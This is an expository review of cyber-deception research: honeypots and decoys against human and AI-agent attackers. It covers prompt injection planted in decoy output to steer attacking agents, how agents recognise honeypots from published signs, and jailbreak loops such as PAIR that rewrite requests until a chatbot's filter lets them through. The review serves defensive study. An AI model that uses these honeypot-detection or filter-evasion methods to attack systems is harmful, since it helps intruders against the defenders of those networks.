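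None of the large experiments had live defenders. The Tularosa participants could hunt for decoys and set off thousands of alarms without losing access. Real attackers who expected a response might move more quietly, as the pilot team did once it had read the manual. The experiments therefore show that decoys can give early warning of noisy attackers, but not how often a security team would act on the warning in time. One of Reeves and Ashenden's participants, who had worked in such a team, recalled deleting alerts in bulk because there were too many to read.

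It's also hard to study deterrence with people who are paid to attack. A criminal who suspects a trap can go after another company, but a hired tester has to stay until the end of the day. Testers face no risk of arrest, and they may differ from criminals in other ways. The Tularosa participants scored higher than average on agreeableness, which includes trust and compliance, so they might be more likely to believe a warning. All of them worked for US companies.

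These experiments don't show how much deception adds to a well-hardened network. The Tularosa researchers left several real machines open to EternalBlue because participants would otherwise have had little to exploit. Decoys and a warning together reduced EternalBlue attacks on real machines from 3.87 to 0.87 per person, but installing Microsoft's patch would have made all of those attacks fail. A fairer test would give one group of defenders decoys and another the same time and money for patching, then compare what the attackers stole.

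## Experiments with AI agents as attackers

AI agents make comparisons of this kind much easier. An AI agent is a language model that uses tools and takes many steps by itself to reach a goal. Researchers can set the same agent on the same target dozens of times, with and without each defence, and a program can check whether it really broke in. The results matter in practice because criminals already use such agents. *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents* (Roh, Ryu and colleagues, 2026) describes ARTEX, an open-source framework that coordinates several agents in one attack. ARTEX came out in July 2026, and by late August thieves and spies were using it in real intrusions.

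An attacking agent works in a loop. The model reads its goal and the record of earlier steps, chooses a command, runs it, and adds the output to the record. The defender controls much of that output, so a false reply becomes part of the text the model uses to choose its next step. Models can also mistake text in the output for instructions from their operator. A defender can exploit this by planting instructions there, a technique known as prompt injection.

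If an AI agent finds a working way in, it may go straight for its goal and never look at the decoys. It can also test a suspicious password in seconds and drop it after one failure, whereas people in the Tularosa Study often blamed themselves and kept repeating an exploit that could not work.

Questionnaires suggest that AI agents are easier to mislead than humans. *Hacking the Hackers* (Prinos, Brush and Denton, 2026), a study by the security company Horizon3, compared 10,962 decisions by 21 AI models with those of 47 human red-teamers, and reports that the models fell for deception more often. The humans were deceived about 37% of the time, according to the blogger hrbrmstr in *Rethinking Cyber Deception for AI Attackers* (2026). Roh and colleagues report that the models even kept acting on traps they said they had recognised. But questionnaire answers don't show whether deception would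 have protected a real target.

### The first traps for agents

In *Hacking Back the AI-Hacker*, Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese (2024) presented Mantis, a program that uses prompt injection against attackers. Mantis runs decoys, such as a file server that lets anyone log in without a password. When an agent logs in, the decoy adds instructions to its reply that the model reads but a person looking at the screen would not see. Mantis does this only after a break-in because honest users have no reason to get that far, and because agents were easier to steer once they had made some progress.

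Some of Mantis's instructions send the agent into an endless tree of fake folders with promising names. Others get it to run a command that gives the defender control of the attacker's own computer, which raises legal problems. The best of the three agents in the study ran on GPT-4o or Claude 3.5 Sonnet and attacked three very easy practice machines. It succeeded in 56 of 60 attacks without Mantis and 7 of 180 with it. Agents in the folder tree never turned back, even when one folder contained thousands of others.

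In the same month, Reworr and Volkov (2024), in *LLM Agent Honeypot*, used prompt injection to find out whether anyone was attacking with AI agents. They put honeypots on the open internet, with a login message containing an instruction for any language model to enter a meaningless command. Ordinary attack programs can't follow the instruction, and people need several seconds to read it and type an answer, so a quick correct reply suggests an AI agent.

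In about three months, the honeypots in Palisade Research's *LLM Agent Honeypot* recorded 8,130,731 interactions and eight possible agents. One typically replied within 1.7 seconds. Another often paused for more than ten seconds and was probably a person. By December 2025, the project's public dashboard showed 16.6 million interactions, 14 possible agents and three confirmed ones. There may have been many more, because the honeypots miss any agent that ignores the request.

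Ayzenshteyn, Weiss and Mirsky (2025), in *Cloak, Honey, Trap*, relied less on injected instructions. Most of the 15 techniques in their tool, CHeaT, exploit other weaknesses of language models, such as their biases and limited memory. Some trap an agent in a loop, and others plant honeytokens that appeal mainly to AI attackers. The tool protected all 11 practice machines on which they tried it.

### Lures beside an open flaw

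Planted lures did much worse against newer models. *AgentSnare* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 lures, based partly on Mantis and CHeaT, around 15 web applications from CVE-Bench, a benchmark of real published flaws. The attackers were Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4, MiniMax M3 and GLM-5.3, each given three attempts per application and up to 200 tool calls per attempt. Each model broke into the same number of applications with the lures as with no defence, for a total of 29 of the 60 combinations of model and application in both cases.

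The agents' records show why. The agents ignored six of the 13 lures, including the injected instructions, because these had nothing to do with what they were trying at the time. They tried another five, such as planted login details, but dropped them after one or two checks. The last two lures used oddly written text to try to confuse the model, but the agents cleaned up the text while continuing with an exploit they already knew to work.

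AgentSnare builds its decoy during the attack. It advertises a fake maintenance login in places where testers routinely look, such as comments in a web page's code. The login leads to an imitation computer. When the attacking agent opens a file that doesn't exist yet, a small language model invents one that fits what the agent has been looking for. A separate program records every invented fact and rejects contradictions, so a password from one fake file still works on a fake database later.

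With AgentSnare running, the models broke into none of the 60 targets, although the real flaws stayed open. Behind the same fake login, two other interactive honeypots let some attacks through. Cowrie, which follows a fixed script, let through 19, and HoneyLLMd, which uses a language model, let through 13. AgentSnare also stopped every attack by an agent designed to look for decoys.

The consistency of the fake computer seems to have mattered. In a further test with no defence, the attacking model could break into six of the 15 applications. It could break into four when the defence was a general-purpose language model that made up each reply as it went along. The number fell to one when Wang and colleagues added the program that keeps track of the facts, and to none with their specially trained small model.

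On average, the decoy took up half of the agents' tool calls. The lost time alone probably doesn't explain the result, because Claude Opus 4.6 went from 13 successes to none while still making about half of its calls elsewhere. Much of the effect seems to come from agents mistakenly believing they had succeeded. Of the 724 times that agents submitted evidence that they had completed the task, 648 relied on something from the decoy. But the experiment limited each attempt to 200 calls, and an attacker allowed more calls might eventually return to the real flaw.

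Wang, Yu and Sun (2026), in *AgentTrap*, also left the real flaw open but had much weaker results. They tested eight publicly available attack agents, each with two language models and three runs per model. The web application had one page with a real flaw and a separate fake page. If an agent persisted with the fake page, the page showed increasingly strong signs of being vulnerable and finally requested an API key, the secret code that gives the attacker access to his language model.

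Without a defence, 46 of the 48 attacks succeeded (95.8%). With AgentTrap, 38 succeeded (79.2%), and with a simpler decoy that always gave the same fake reply, 44 succeeded. Two agents accounted for most of AgentTrap's effect: CAI's successes fell from six to two, and PentestAgent's from five to three. Four of the eight agents broke in every time, with or without the trap. CAI and PentestAgent also gave away API keys in a total of nine runs. In several other agents, the model identified the request for the key as attempted theft and refused.

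The difficulty of the real attack probably explains part of the difference between the two systems. With no defence in place, the agents in AgentTrap's tests nearly always found the real flaw, while those in AgentSnare's succeeded less than half the time. AgentSnare's agents therefore probably searched for longer and had more chances to run into the decoy. The bait also differed, as AgentSnare offered what looked like progress towards the goal, while AgentTrap asked the attacker to hand over a secret, which is more suspicious.

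### Moving the attacker to a copy

With either system, the target is safe only as long as the agent chooses the bait. Roh and colleagues remove this weakness by moving a confirmed attacker to a copy of the application. Their AI agents attempted the 40 critical tasks in CVE-Bench, and succeeded if they did any of eight kinds of harm, such as reading a secret file or logging in as the administrator. The agents knew the web address but not which application they were attacking or what vulnerability it had. The researchers told them to be sceptical of conveniently placed shortcuts.

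The defence works as follows:

1. Before any attack, an AI agent reads the application's source code and lists up to ten places where an attack seems likely. It doesn't know what the real flaw is.
2. A second agent uses this list to design lures: fake pages, hints that lead to them, and fake passwords and keys. The fake pages use addresses that don't exist on the real application, so honest users have little reason to request them.
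3. During the attack, a program called a router checks every request. It marks a visitor as a suspect if he sends a recognisable attack, such as a database command in a login field, or requests five missing pages within twenty requests.
4. It confirms him as an attacker if he uses a fake key, opens a fake page, or sends an attack to one of the places on the first agent's list.
5. From then on, every new request from this visitor goes to the shadow, an isolated copy of the application with the same flaw but a fake secret.

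Claude Opus 4.8 planned the lures and was also the attacker in the first experiment. Roh and colleagues had developed the defence on the same 40 tasks, so they then switched the attacker to ARTEX, running on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and finally built 20 new tasks. They also tested an extended version of the defence with more rules for confirming attackers and a language model that adds new lures to the copy during the attack.

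| Attacker and tasks | Real break-ins, no defence | Real break-ins, planned lures | Break-ins on the copy only, planned lures | Real break-ins, extended version | Break-ins on the copy only, extended version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8, 40 tasks | 26 | 5 | not recorded | 1 | not recorded |
| ARTEX, same 40 tasks | 20 | 0 (31 valid runs) | 14 | 0 | 21 |
| ARTEX, 20 new tasks | 15 | 0 | 12 | 0 | 14 |

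Across both versions, ARTEX broke into the copy, and only the copy, on 61 of 120 tasks. This is deflection in the strict sense.

The findings of zero real break-ins are less certain than they look, because each task had only one run per version. Nine of the 40 tasks with planned lures had no valid run, mostly because ARTEX used a forbidden web tool, though none of those recorded runs broke into the real application either. ARTEX could break into 30 of the tasks that did have a valid run when there was no defence. On those 30, the true rate of real break-ins with the planned lures could still be as high as about 12%.

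ARTEX also kept a memory between tasks, and in some tasks this memory included records of an earlier attack on the same flaw. The fall in real break-ins was still statistically significant when Roh and colleagues excluded those tasks.

### How much of the protection came from deception

The defence has to recognise an attacker before it can move him, and it relied only partly on fake items to do so. In 28 of the 51 valid ARTEX runs with the planned lures, the router confirmed the attacker because ARTEX sent an attack to a place on the first agent's list. This is ordinary intrusion detection, guided by a good guess about where the application is weak. In the other 23, ARTEX opened a fake page or used another fake part of the application.

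The lures were useful when the first agent's list missed the real flaw. For the 40 original tasks, its lists included the part of the program with the flaw in only 22 of 39 cases. The list missed the flaw in six of the 15 tasks that ARTEX could break into without a defence and that had a valid run with the lures. The router still caught ARTEX in all six, because ARTEX first touched a lure or attacked another place on the list.

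Once an attacker is confirmed, isolation protects the real application whatever the attacker believes. If the router had blocked the attacker instead, later requests would not have reached the real application either. Roh and colleagues did not test a version that blocks attackers, so the fall from 26 break-ins to 5 does not show how much deception adds to detection and blocking.

A copy's advantage over a block is that the attacker may not notice it. A blocked attacker knows that the defender has caught him, and can return from another network address as a new visitor. An attacker on the copy has less reason to change address. On the new tasks, ARTEX typically went on attacking the copy for almost 25 minutes, close to its full time limit. But the experiment couldn't measure this advantage, because the router could already identify all the attacking traffic as coming from one visitor. In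 a real deployment, it would have to determine which requests came from the same visitor.

The fake secrets are better evidence of the effect of the deception itself. ARTEX reported one as genuine in 30 of its 110 valid runs with deception, and in 20 of those 30 runs it had no working exploit. In one run, it found that a leaked administrator password was a decoy because the login failed, but then reported a fake key from the same file as real. Opus 4.8 never submitted a fake secret in 80 runs, yet its real break-ins fell as well. The protection therefore doesn't depend on the attacker believing what it finds on the copy, though an attacker that is fooled may stop looking.

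The remaining danger is an attack that succeeds before the router confirms the visitor. With the planned lures, Opus 4.8 broke in four times, and in a fifth case it received the real secret before confirmation. The router usually confirmed ARTEX within half a minute, after five or six requests. But in one run, ARTEX sent more than 31,000 requests to an upload address that didn't exist, and the router confirmed it only after 133 seconds, when ARTEX opened a fake page. None of those requests reached the flawed part of the program.

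The experiment treats the flaws in these tasks as unknown to the defender, although all of them have public fixes and patching them would have been simpler than deception. The defender needs a second copy of the application and access to its source code. For each application, planning cost a little over two dollars and took 7 to 16 minutes.

### Hardening with and without deception

In *Optional Traps*, Ghifiardi (2026) tested what deception adds when the defender knows about the flaw. The target was a small web service with protected records. In the original version, a debug page meant for programmers revealed the real key to anyone who opened it. The hardened version had no debug page. In the version with deception, the page gave out a fake key, and anyone who used it lost access for 15 minutes.

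An AI agent attacked each version 20 times. It stole the records in all 20 attacks on the original service and in none of the attacks on the other two versions. Deception prevented no thefts beyond those that hardening prevented, but it let the service identify and shut out the attacker in 19 of 20 sessions. In the remaining session, the agent saw the fake key but tried a different one, and failed.

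This is strong evidence that removing the leak worked. It is only weak evidence that deception can't prevent theft, because hardening had already reduced thefts to zero and deception could not reduce them further (a floor effect). In the earlier example with three servers, masking still halved the loss after hardening because other valuable machines remained open to attack. Here, hardening closed the only known way in. Testing whether deception prevents additional thefts would require a second flaw that the defender had missed.

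Another of Ghifiardi's tests shows how detection could stop an attack that hardening had not. The test program gave an attacking client a valid key and then logged it in to a honeypot. This set off an alarm that cancelled the client's access, and the service refused its next request for the records within about 0.3 seconds, despite its valid key. Another client completed all 100 of its requests. But this was a scripted check with no AI agent, and a real thief with a valid key might have taken the records before touching a honeypot.

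The agents in these studies were also weak. The main comparison used a 4-billion-parameter language model, which is small enough to run locally. Its instructions included the locations of the debug page and the records, so it didn't have to discover either. In a later test, several agents using a 9.7-billion-parameter model attacked together and stole nothing, but they would have failed even without a defence because all 90 of their requests for the records went to an address that didn't exist.

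### Putting the bait in the attacker's way

The same 9.7-billion-parameter model had done better in an earlier test. Ghifiardi left the real key on the debug page and placed decoys elsewhere, including a backup file with a fake key. The agent opened the debug page, took the real key and copied the records in six requests, without accessing a decoy. It did the same when one of the decoys was an endless list of fake pages. Each setup was run only once, but the two sessions show that a decoy can fail completely when the agent has already found a working path to the records.

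So Ghifiardi then put the fake key on the debug page itself, which removed the leak and placed the bait where the agent was going to look anyway. The lists of likely weak points in the Gingerbread House study have a similar advantage, since attackers who try the obvious flaws reveal themselves even if they take no interest in anything fake.

Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues (2026), in *Say Shibboleth*, apply this idea to identifying attackers. They note that language models are getting better at resisting injected instructions, so their traps don't depend on such instructions. For example, a fake server offers login details but first requires a written record of the change the agent wants to make. The agent writes one to get the login details, and the wording helps reveal which language model it uses. Together, the wording and the name the agent gives when asked identified the right model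 out of 15 about 90% of the time.

Bait can also use up effort on a path that the attacker has to search. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cheap to Hypothesize, Costly to Verify*, studied agents that look for unknown flaws in a program's source code. Checking a suspected flaw takes such an agent about 11 times as long as forming the suspicion, because the agent has to trace the code, run it and try to make it crash. In 300 recorded runs, checking took up 74% of the agents' time, and they gave up on 63% of the checks they started.

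The RedHerring system adds fake flaws to the code. Each looks like a real flaw from another program, but its dangerous step runs only if the input meets an impossible condition. One version requires a whole number whose square leaves a particular remainder when divided by a large number N. With N = 21, no square leaves a remainder of 5. A defender who knows that 3 is a factor of 21 can prove this, because such a square would leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 3, and squares leave only 0 or 1. If N is the product of two enormous secret primes, the defender, who knows them, can still easily check that no such square exists, but nobody knows a fast way to check without the primes.

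Across 33 open-source projects and five language models, the fake flaws reduced the number of real flaws found by 39% to 60%. Agents spent 31% to 52% of their output checking fake flaws. When Zhang and colleagues warned an agent that there might be fake flaws, it still found 37% fewer real flaws than an agent given the same warning but code without any fake flaws.

Fake flaws protect even real flaws that the defender doesn't know about. But the agents had a fixed budget, and an attacker with a larger one could check more suspected flaws. The fake flaws would presumably also waste honest researchers' time, so real flaws might stay unrepaired for longer, as they can in closed systems.

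### When honest agents take the bait

Decoy alarms are reliable only if legitimate users leave the decoys alone, and AI agents may not. In one of Ghifiardi's tests, an agent with a legitimate job had the correct key in its instructions but still opened the debug page, found the fake key, used it instead of its own and lost access. In another test, a legitimate agent saw the fake key and didn't use it. Two cases can't show how common the mistake is, but the first agent wasn't obviously malfunctioning. It was looking for something that would help with its task, and bait attracts attacking agents for the same reason.

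Even occasional mistakes could make the alarms much less useful. In the earlier example with invented numbers, honest employees touched a decoy on one day in ten thousand, and an alarm meant a 75% chance of an intruder. If the company's own AI agents touched the decoy on one day in a hundred, the chance would fall to about 3%.

Roh and colleagues checked for false alarms by sending a harmless program to follow links on each application after the attack. In 117 runs, the router marked the program as a suspect twice and never confirmed it as an attacker. But the program didn't log in, search or upload files, and it had no task that a fake key might seem to help with, so the result is little evidence of how the router would treat honest AI agents.

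A mistake also does more harm when the response is automatic. Ghifiardi's service restores access after 15 minutes, and an agent that gets an error message can at least report it. The router in the Gingerbread House study never moves a visitor back to the real application, so an honest agent wrongly confirmed as an attacker could keep entering orders or updating records on the copy without any sign that its work was being lost.

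## Tests of whether attackers can recognise decoys

The professionals in the Tularosa Study almost never identified a decoy, even after a warning, but they had no list of signs to look for. An attacker who knows how a particular honeypot program behaves can do much better, and an AI agent can apply that knowledge to every machine it scans.

### Why imitations differ from the real thing

A low-interaction honeypot has to answer requests as a real server would. Most developers use a ready-made software library to handle connections and add an imitation of a particular server. In *Bitter Harvest*, Vetterl and Clayton (2018) found thousands of small differences between honeypots built this way and the programs they imitate.

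Some differences arise because internet standards leave details open, so two programs can both follow a standard and still answer an unusual request differently. Others arise because real programs change. The developers of OpenSSH, the most common program for remote login, stopped following one recommendation in the standard because it brought no security benefit. Honeypot developers missed the change, and their imitations were recognisable partly because they followed the standard more closely than OpenSSH did.

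Vetterl and Clayton sent large numbers of requests to real servers and honeypots in the laboratory, picked the requests that the two answered most differently, and sent those to servers across the internet. In the second round of scans, which ended in January 2018, they identified 7,605 honeypots of nine kinds. The requests left no meaningful entries in the honeypots' logs, so an operator would not have known that somebody had recognised the decoy.

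A published sign of a decoy can stay useful to attackers for years. Even if the developer corrects the program, each operator has to install the new version, and attackers can read the publication in the meantime. Of the 2,779 honeypots that imitated remote-login servers, 27% had not been updated in 31 months. That share corresponds to the 758 running Kippo, whose development ended in 2015, so their operators would have had to switch to its successor, Cowrie. Of those 758, 546 still showed a sign that had been public for 44 months.

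Operators also made their decoys easy to link. Each remote-login server should have its own cryptographic key, but in the first scan 1,006 honeypots shared just 71 keys. An attacker who recognised one honeypot could have found others by looking for the same key.

### Decoys among industrial systems

A decoy that imitates a real system perfectly can still be in the wrong place. In *All that Glitters is not Gold*, Mladenov, Erdődi and Smaragdakis (2025) looked for honeypots among industrial control systems reachable from the internet, the computers that run equipment such as pumps and power stations. Using existing scan data covering 17 industrial protocols, they suspected about 15% of some 140,000 systems of being honeypots in April 2024, and about 25% of some 150,000 in January 2025.

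The estimate rests on indirect evidence. Known faults in honeypot software counted as strong evidence, but most of the classification relied on where a system was and how many services it offered. For example, there is little reason to put a controller for factory equipment in a commercial data centre. Some of the suspected honeypots may therefore be real systems with an unusual set-up. Without those that Mladenov and colleagues classed as low-confidence, the share for April 2024 falls from 15% to about 10%.

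These circumstances alone would have exposed over 90% of the honeypots the researchers had already identified from software faults. But the operators of those honeypots had left known faults in place, and may have been equally careless about location. The method would count a carefully placed decoy as real. It is also poorly suited to a company's internal network, where decoys sit among the real machines.

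The share of decoys varied greatly by protocol, reaching 92% for one that few real systems used. For most industrial systems, the share was too low to deter the attacker in the earlier example, who stayed away only if more than 67% of hosts were decoys.

### Giving an AI agent the telltale signs

*Rouxii*, published in September 2026 by researchers at the Technical University of Denmark, tested what happens when an AI agent knows the published signs of a honeypot. The agent scanned a target machine, chose which services to examine, and decided whether each was real or a honeypot. The target ran different combinations of a real remote-login server and three widely used open-source honeypots: Cowrie, Conpot, which imitates an industrial controller, and GasPot, which imitates a fuel-tank gauge. Three open models, each with roughly 30 billion parameters, controlled the agent in turn.

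The researchers compared two groups of runs that used the same models, tools and targets and differed only in the prompt. In one group the prompt contained the raw results of each scan, and in the other it also listed known honeypot signs in those results and included instructions for classifying a service from them. The experiment produced 1,544 attack reports, 792 from these two groups and the rest from two existing attack programs, PentestGPT and HackingBuddy.

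| Service examined | Called a honeypot, without hints | Called a honeypot, with hints |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation remote-login server | 98 of 144 (68%) | 141 of 144 (98%) |
| Web page of the imitation controller | 82 of 216 (38%) | 215 of 216 (over 99%) |
| Imitation industrial protocols | 9 of 648 (1%) | 623 of 648 (96%) |
| All honeypots | 189 of 1,008 (19%) | 979 of 1,008 (97%) |
| Real remote-login server (false alarms) | 7 of 142 (5%) | 1 of 142 (0.7%) |

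The agents without hints saw nearly the same evidence as those with hints. On the industrial honeypots, the telltale signs appeared in 853 of 857 cases without hints and in all 861 cases with hints. The researchers conclude that the agents without hints failed because they did not know what the signs meant. The results by service support this, since the models did best on remote login, which is common in their training data, and worst on specialised industrial protocols.

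However, the prompt marked the signs and gave the rule for interpreting them, so the 97% shows that a model can apply such a rule reliably, but much less about whether it could work one out. The agents without hints sometimes found evidence of their own, but it was not always good. In one run, PentestGPT correctly called a web page a honeypot partly because the page gave a date in the future, 16 July 2026. That was probably the date of the test, which the model took for the future because its training data ended earlier. The same reasoning would lead it to mistake a real server showing the current date for a honeypot.

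The false-alarm rate of 0.7% comes from a single real server that the agents examined repeatedly, so it may not hold for servers with unusual settings. The test included no real industrial devices, so an agent that called every industrial service a honeypot would have scored 100% on that part. The results therefore don't measure how often an informed agent would dismiss a real controller.

This gap also affects the researchers' conclusion about PentestGPT. It reached a verdict on only 38% of the honeypots, often because its tools did not support the industrial protocols and it kept waiting for a response. With one of the models, runs averaged almost two and a half hours. The researchers count this as a success for the honeypots, but a real controller might have delayed it just as long.

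Known open-source honeypots are the easiest decoys for an attacker to recognise, because anyone can download the programs, study them and publish their faults. Two of the three in the experiment had featured in earlier work on detecting industrial honeypots. The experiment therefore shows that a defender should not rely on a standard honeypot to fool an informed agent, but not that the agent would recognise a decoy whose telltale signs it didn't know.

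### Spending a limited budget by suspicion

An attacker can benefit from suspecting that a machine is a decoy, even without being certain. In *LLM-Based Penetration Testing in the Presence of Honeypots*, Xie, Nagasubramaniam and colleagues (2026) gave an AI agent 20 machines, eight of them honeypots, and a budget of one to five dollars for using the language model. The agent's suspicions came from separate detection programs, so the experiment did not test the model's own judgement.

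The first program examined each machine from outside. It rejected half the honeypots and none of the real machines. The agent then ranked the remaining machines by how genuine they looked and how serious their flaws were. It lowered a machine's rank as it spent more money on that machine. If the agent broke into a machine, a second program checked whether the machine behaved like a working computer and could send data out. If the machine failed this check, the agent moved on.

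With five dollars, the agent broke into 3.66 real machines on average, compared with 3.00 when it divided the money equally among the machines and 2.33 when it chose targets at random. With one dollar, all three methods averaged 0.33, because a single break-in used up most of the money. There were only three runs for each budget, so the five-dollar averages come from totals of 11, 9 and 7 break-ins. The agent also could not break into more than four of the 12 real machines, however it spent its money.

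Recognising honeypots seems to explain only part of the improvement. With the five-dollar budget, the agent spent 18 cents on honeypots under the full method, 23 cents under equal division and 20 cents under random choice. When Xie and colleagues removed the first detection program, spending on honeypots rose to 61 cents, but total break-ins fell only from 11 to 10. Removing the second program reduced the total to eight. The rule for giving up on a machine, which lowered its rank as costs mounted, mattered more than detection. Without it, the agent broke into one machine in three runs.

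The check after a break-in reduced the average cost of entering a honeypot from 50 cents to 4 cents, and it classified all 16 machines in its test correctly. But Xie and colleagues had set up the honeypots to block outgoing connections and the real machines to allow them, which made the two easy to tell apart. Many companies also restrict outgoing connections from real servers for security. An agent using this check might mistake such a server for a honeypot and abandon it, though the researchers did not test this.

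### Recognising a trap and attacking it anyway

An attacker that recognises a trap may still attack it. In Horizon3's questionnaire study, *Hacking the Hackers*, AI models marked traps for attack 78.5% of the time, about twice the human rate. When a model had named a trap in its reasoning, it still attacked 73% of the time and avoided the trap only 20% of the time. Claude Opus 4.8 mentioned traps in 98% of its answers and fell for 73% of traps, while Llama 4 Maverick mentioned them in 10% and fell for 68%. Across the 21 models, how often a model recognised traps was almost unrelated to how often it attacked them (rank correlation 0.08).

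Some of this gap may come from how the study counted. In one printed example, Kimi K2.5 called two lines of a report decoys and then attacked a third without recognising that it was also a trap. In another, Claude Opus 4.7 wrote that an extremely old version number might belong to a honeypot but was "worth probing".

That second answer can be rational, because an attacker who suspects a decoy should still go ahead if the possible gain outweighs the risk. If attacking a decoy carries no penalty, he should attack whenever there is any chance that the target is real. The questionnaire imposed no penalty for marking a trap, and an agent that has not been told to avoid detection may see no penalty in a real attack either.

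Experiments therefore need to measure recognition and avoidance separately, because defenders may use a decoy to detect attackers or to deflect them. An agent that identifies the trap but tries it anyway is as easy to detect as one that suspects nothing. Deflection works only if the agent leaves the real target alone. Deception made the human participants less likely to find a real risk, but it did not significantly change how often the AI models found one, and they usually marked both the trap and the real flaw. Suspicion can also protect real machines if it makes an attacker avoid them, even if the attacker never touches a decoy.

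hrbrmstr points out that the answers came from a single prompt, without tools or memory. An agent in a real attack sees what happens when it tries a fake password and can change its plan.

*Rouxii* also asked its agents what they would do next, first without and then with a warning that honeypots were present. When an agent had first chosen to attack, the warning made it switch to avoidance in 23% of cases without hints about the signs of a honeypot, and in 40% with them. The hints therefore made agents more cautious, but most still did not switch. These figures combine honeypots with real services, so some of the agents that switched may have been avoiding a real server. Agents could also choose to attack a honeypot to disrupt it, so choosing to attack did not necessarily mean that an agent was fooled.

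Another experiment suggests that a warning can have a larger effect. According to hrbrmstr, the security company Tracebit repeated the Tularosa Study with AI attackers and found that they, including Claude Opus 4.7, were much less successful when told that decoys might be present. Horizon3's researchers acknowledge that this conflicts with their own results and say the conflict needs further study. Differences in the environment, the prompts or the kinds of decoy could explain it.

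### How defenders can respond

The simplest response is to keep decoys up to date, but this only removes signs that the developer has found and corrected. A custom decoy, such as one that uses a language model to write its replies, avoids signs that attackers have learned from standard software. *ReconPotBench* (2026) tested honeypots that use language models over several rounds of questions and found their answers more realistic than Cowrie's. But the answers became less convincing as the exchange went on, and details such as network addresses did not stay consistent. *SoK* (2025), a survey of these honeypots, concludes that a reasonably intelligent adversary will still recognise them.

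AgentSnare, described in the previous section, addressed this weakness by recording every invented fact, and it stopped an agent designed to look for decoys. This is the most direct evidence that a custom decoy can work against an attacker who suspects one. However, the agent had no list of AgentSnare's own faults, which an attacker who obtained the program could start compiling.

Vetterl and Clayton argue that the only robust long-term way to stop attackers recognising honeypots is for the honeypots to run the same code as the programs they imitate, and they built a modified version of OpenSSH for the honeypot Cowrie to use. Pasquini and colleagues also base their traps on real, working services, but they tested whether the traps could identify the attacker's language model, not whether an attacker could recognise the traps.

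*ICSLure* (2025) describes an elaborate industrial decoy network that represents a wind farm. Once it was online, Censys and Shodan, search engines that catalogue internet-connected devices, both classified its controller as an industrial component. This is a weak test, because Shodan had also failed to detect any of the honeypots that Vetterl and Clayton identified.

*The Global State of Security in Industrial Control Systems* (2021) argues that an attacker can recognise a decoy that uses genuine hardware only by checking whether the sensor readings respond to the controls. But the paper also treats some apparently genuine devices as suspected honeypots because they belonged to a research institution, so a decoy's surroundings can raise suspicion even when its hardware is genuine.

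Rotation means regularly replacing decoys or moving them to new addresses, so an attacker's list of known decoys goes out of date. Vetterl and Clayton expect that operators will have to move honeypots once attackers identify them. But moving a decoy does not fix faults in its software, and a reused key would link the new address to the old one. None of these studies tested whether rotation makes decoys harder to recognise.

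Defenders can also make real machines look like decoys, the two-sided deception discussed earlier. The experiment with 48 human participants found no significant benefit over disguising only the honeypots, and none of the studies of AI agents tried it. It may still have some effect on agents. Even with no disguise, PentestGPT called the real remote-login server a honeypot in 19 of the 101 cases where it reached a verdict, and planting published signs of a honeypot might easily mislead an agent that follows a list of them. But the questionnaire results suggest that some agents would attack the machine even if they thought it was a decoy.

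Inside a private network, an attempt to recognise a decoy can also alert the defender, because an attacker usually has to connect to a machine to test it, and that connection can set off an alarm. The honeypots in Vetterl and Clayton's study kept no useful record of the test, so the defender would need to log connections on the network itself.

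## Experiments with false answers from machine-learning models

Attackers also gather information about machine-learning models. They may want to make an image classifier misread a road sign, copy a model that a company rents out, or get a chatbot to give an answer it normally refuses to give. The first attempt usually fails, so they keep trying. *Analyzing Defensive Misdirection Against Model-Guided Automated Attacks on Agentic AI Systems* (Soosahabi and Namsani, 2026) describes the usual loop for attacks on chatbots, in which one program sends a request, another scores the reply, and the score helps determine the next request. This is a form of reconnaissance, and a false reply can misdirect it just as a false reply to a network scan misdirects an intruder.

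An attacker can learn something even from an honest refusal. *Proactive Defense Against LLM Jailbreak* (Zhao, Peng and colleagues, 2025) examined 100 attacks by PAIR, a program that keeps rewriting a harmful request until a chatbot answers it. A filter on incoming requests stopped 88% of the attacks at the first step, but 80% had got through by the fourth step and all by the fifth. The sample appears to include only attacks that eventually succeeded, so the filter's real failure rate was probably lower. The test also had no comparison in which PAIR could not see the refusals, so some of the rise may come from repetition alone.

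### Trapdoors in an image classifier

An image classifier gives each possible label a score. An attacker who has the model can calculate how each pixel affects the score for the label he wants, adjust the pixels slightly, and repeat. The resulting image, called an adversarial example, looks normal to a person but gets the wrong label from the model. Shan, Wenger and colleagues (2019), in *Gotta Catch 'Em All*, give this search something easy to find:

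1. The defender chooses a faint pattern for each label, such as five small squares of random noise.
2. He trains the model to label ordinary images correctly, but to give the chosen label to any image with that label's pattern.
3. He records a signature for each pattern, which is the average activity of the model's internal units when the pattern is present.
4. He compares the activity that each new image produces with the signature for its label, and flags the image if the two are too similar.

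The pattern, called a trapdoor, creates a shortcut to the label, and the attacker's calculation tends to follow it. The resulting image need not contain the pattern, but it produces similar activity inside the model.

Shan and colleagues tried six standard attack methods on four tasks, from reading handwritten digits to recognising 1,283 faces. With a trapdoor for every label, the detector caught at least 94% of adversarial examples and wrongly flagged 5% of ordinary images. The model's accuracy on ordinary images fell by at most 1.04 percentage points. All of the protection came from detection, since nearly all the attacks still succeeded more than 90% of the time when the detector was off.

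A false-alarm rate of 5% is high for a decoy. Honest users seldom touch a decoy on a network, but this detector checks every image they submit. If one image in a thousand were an attack, only about 2% of flagged images would be attacks.

In 2020, shortly before the paper's formal publication, the security researcher Nicholas Carlini broke the basic version with attacks designed for it. In preliminary tests, Shan and colleagues reduced the attacks' success rate to about 40% by using several trapdoors per label and building the signature from a random 5% of the internal units. But *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent* (2021) reports also evading a version with random sampling, and Shan and colleagues confirmed this result. The 94% figure therefore applies to attackers who have not adapted to the defence.

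### Answers that spoil a copy

An attacker can copy a model by sending it many inputs and training his own model on the answers. Many services return a probability for every label, such as 80% cat, 15% fox and 5% dog, and the copy learns more from these probabilities than from the label "cat" alone.

Orekondy and colleagues introduced prediction poisoning, which alters these probabilities. Each answer the attacker trains on pushes the copy's internal settings in some direction. *Black-Box Dissector* (2021) explains that the defender changes the probabilities so that this push differs as much as possible from the one the original probabilities would have given. A later method, gradient redirection, instead pushes the settings in a direction the defender chooses. *How to Steer Your Adversary* (2022) reports that it disturbs the copy's training more than prediction poisoning did. Another defence,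 adaptive misinformation, gives wrong answers mainly to inputs unlike those the model was built for, on the assumption that honest users rarely send them.

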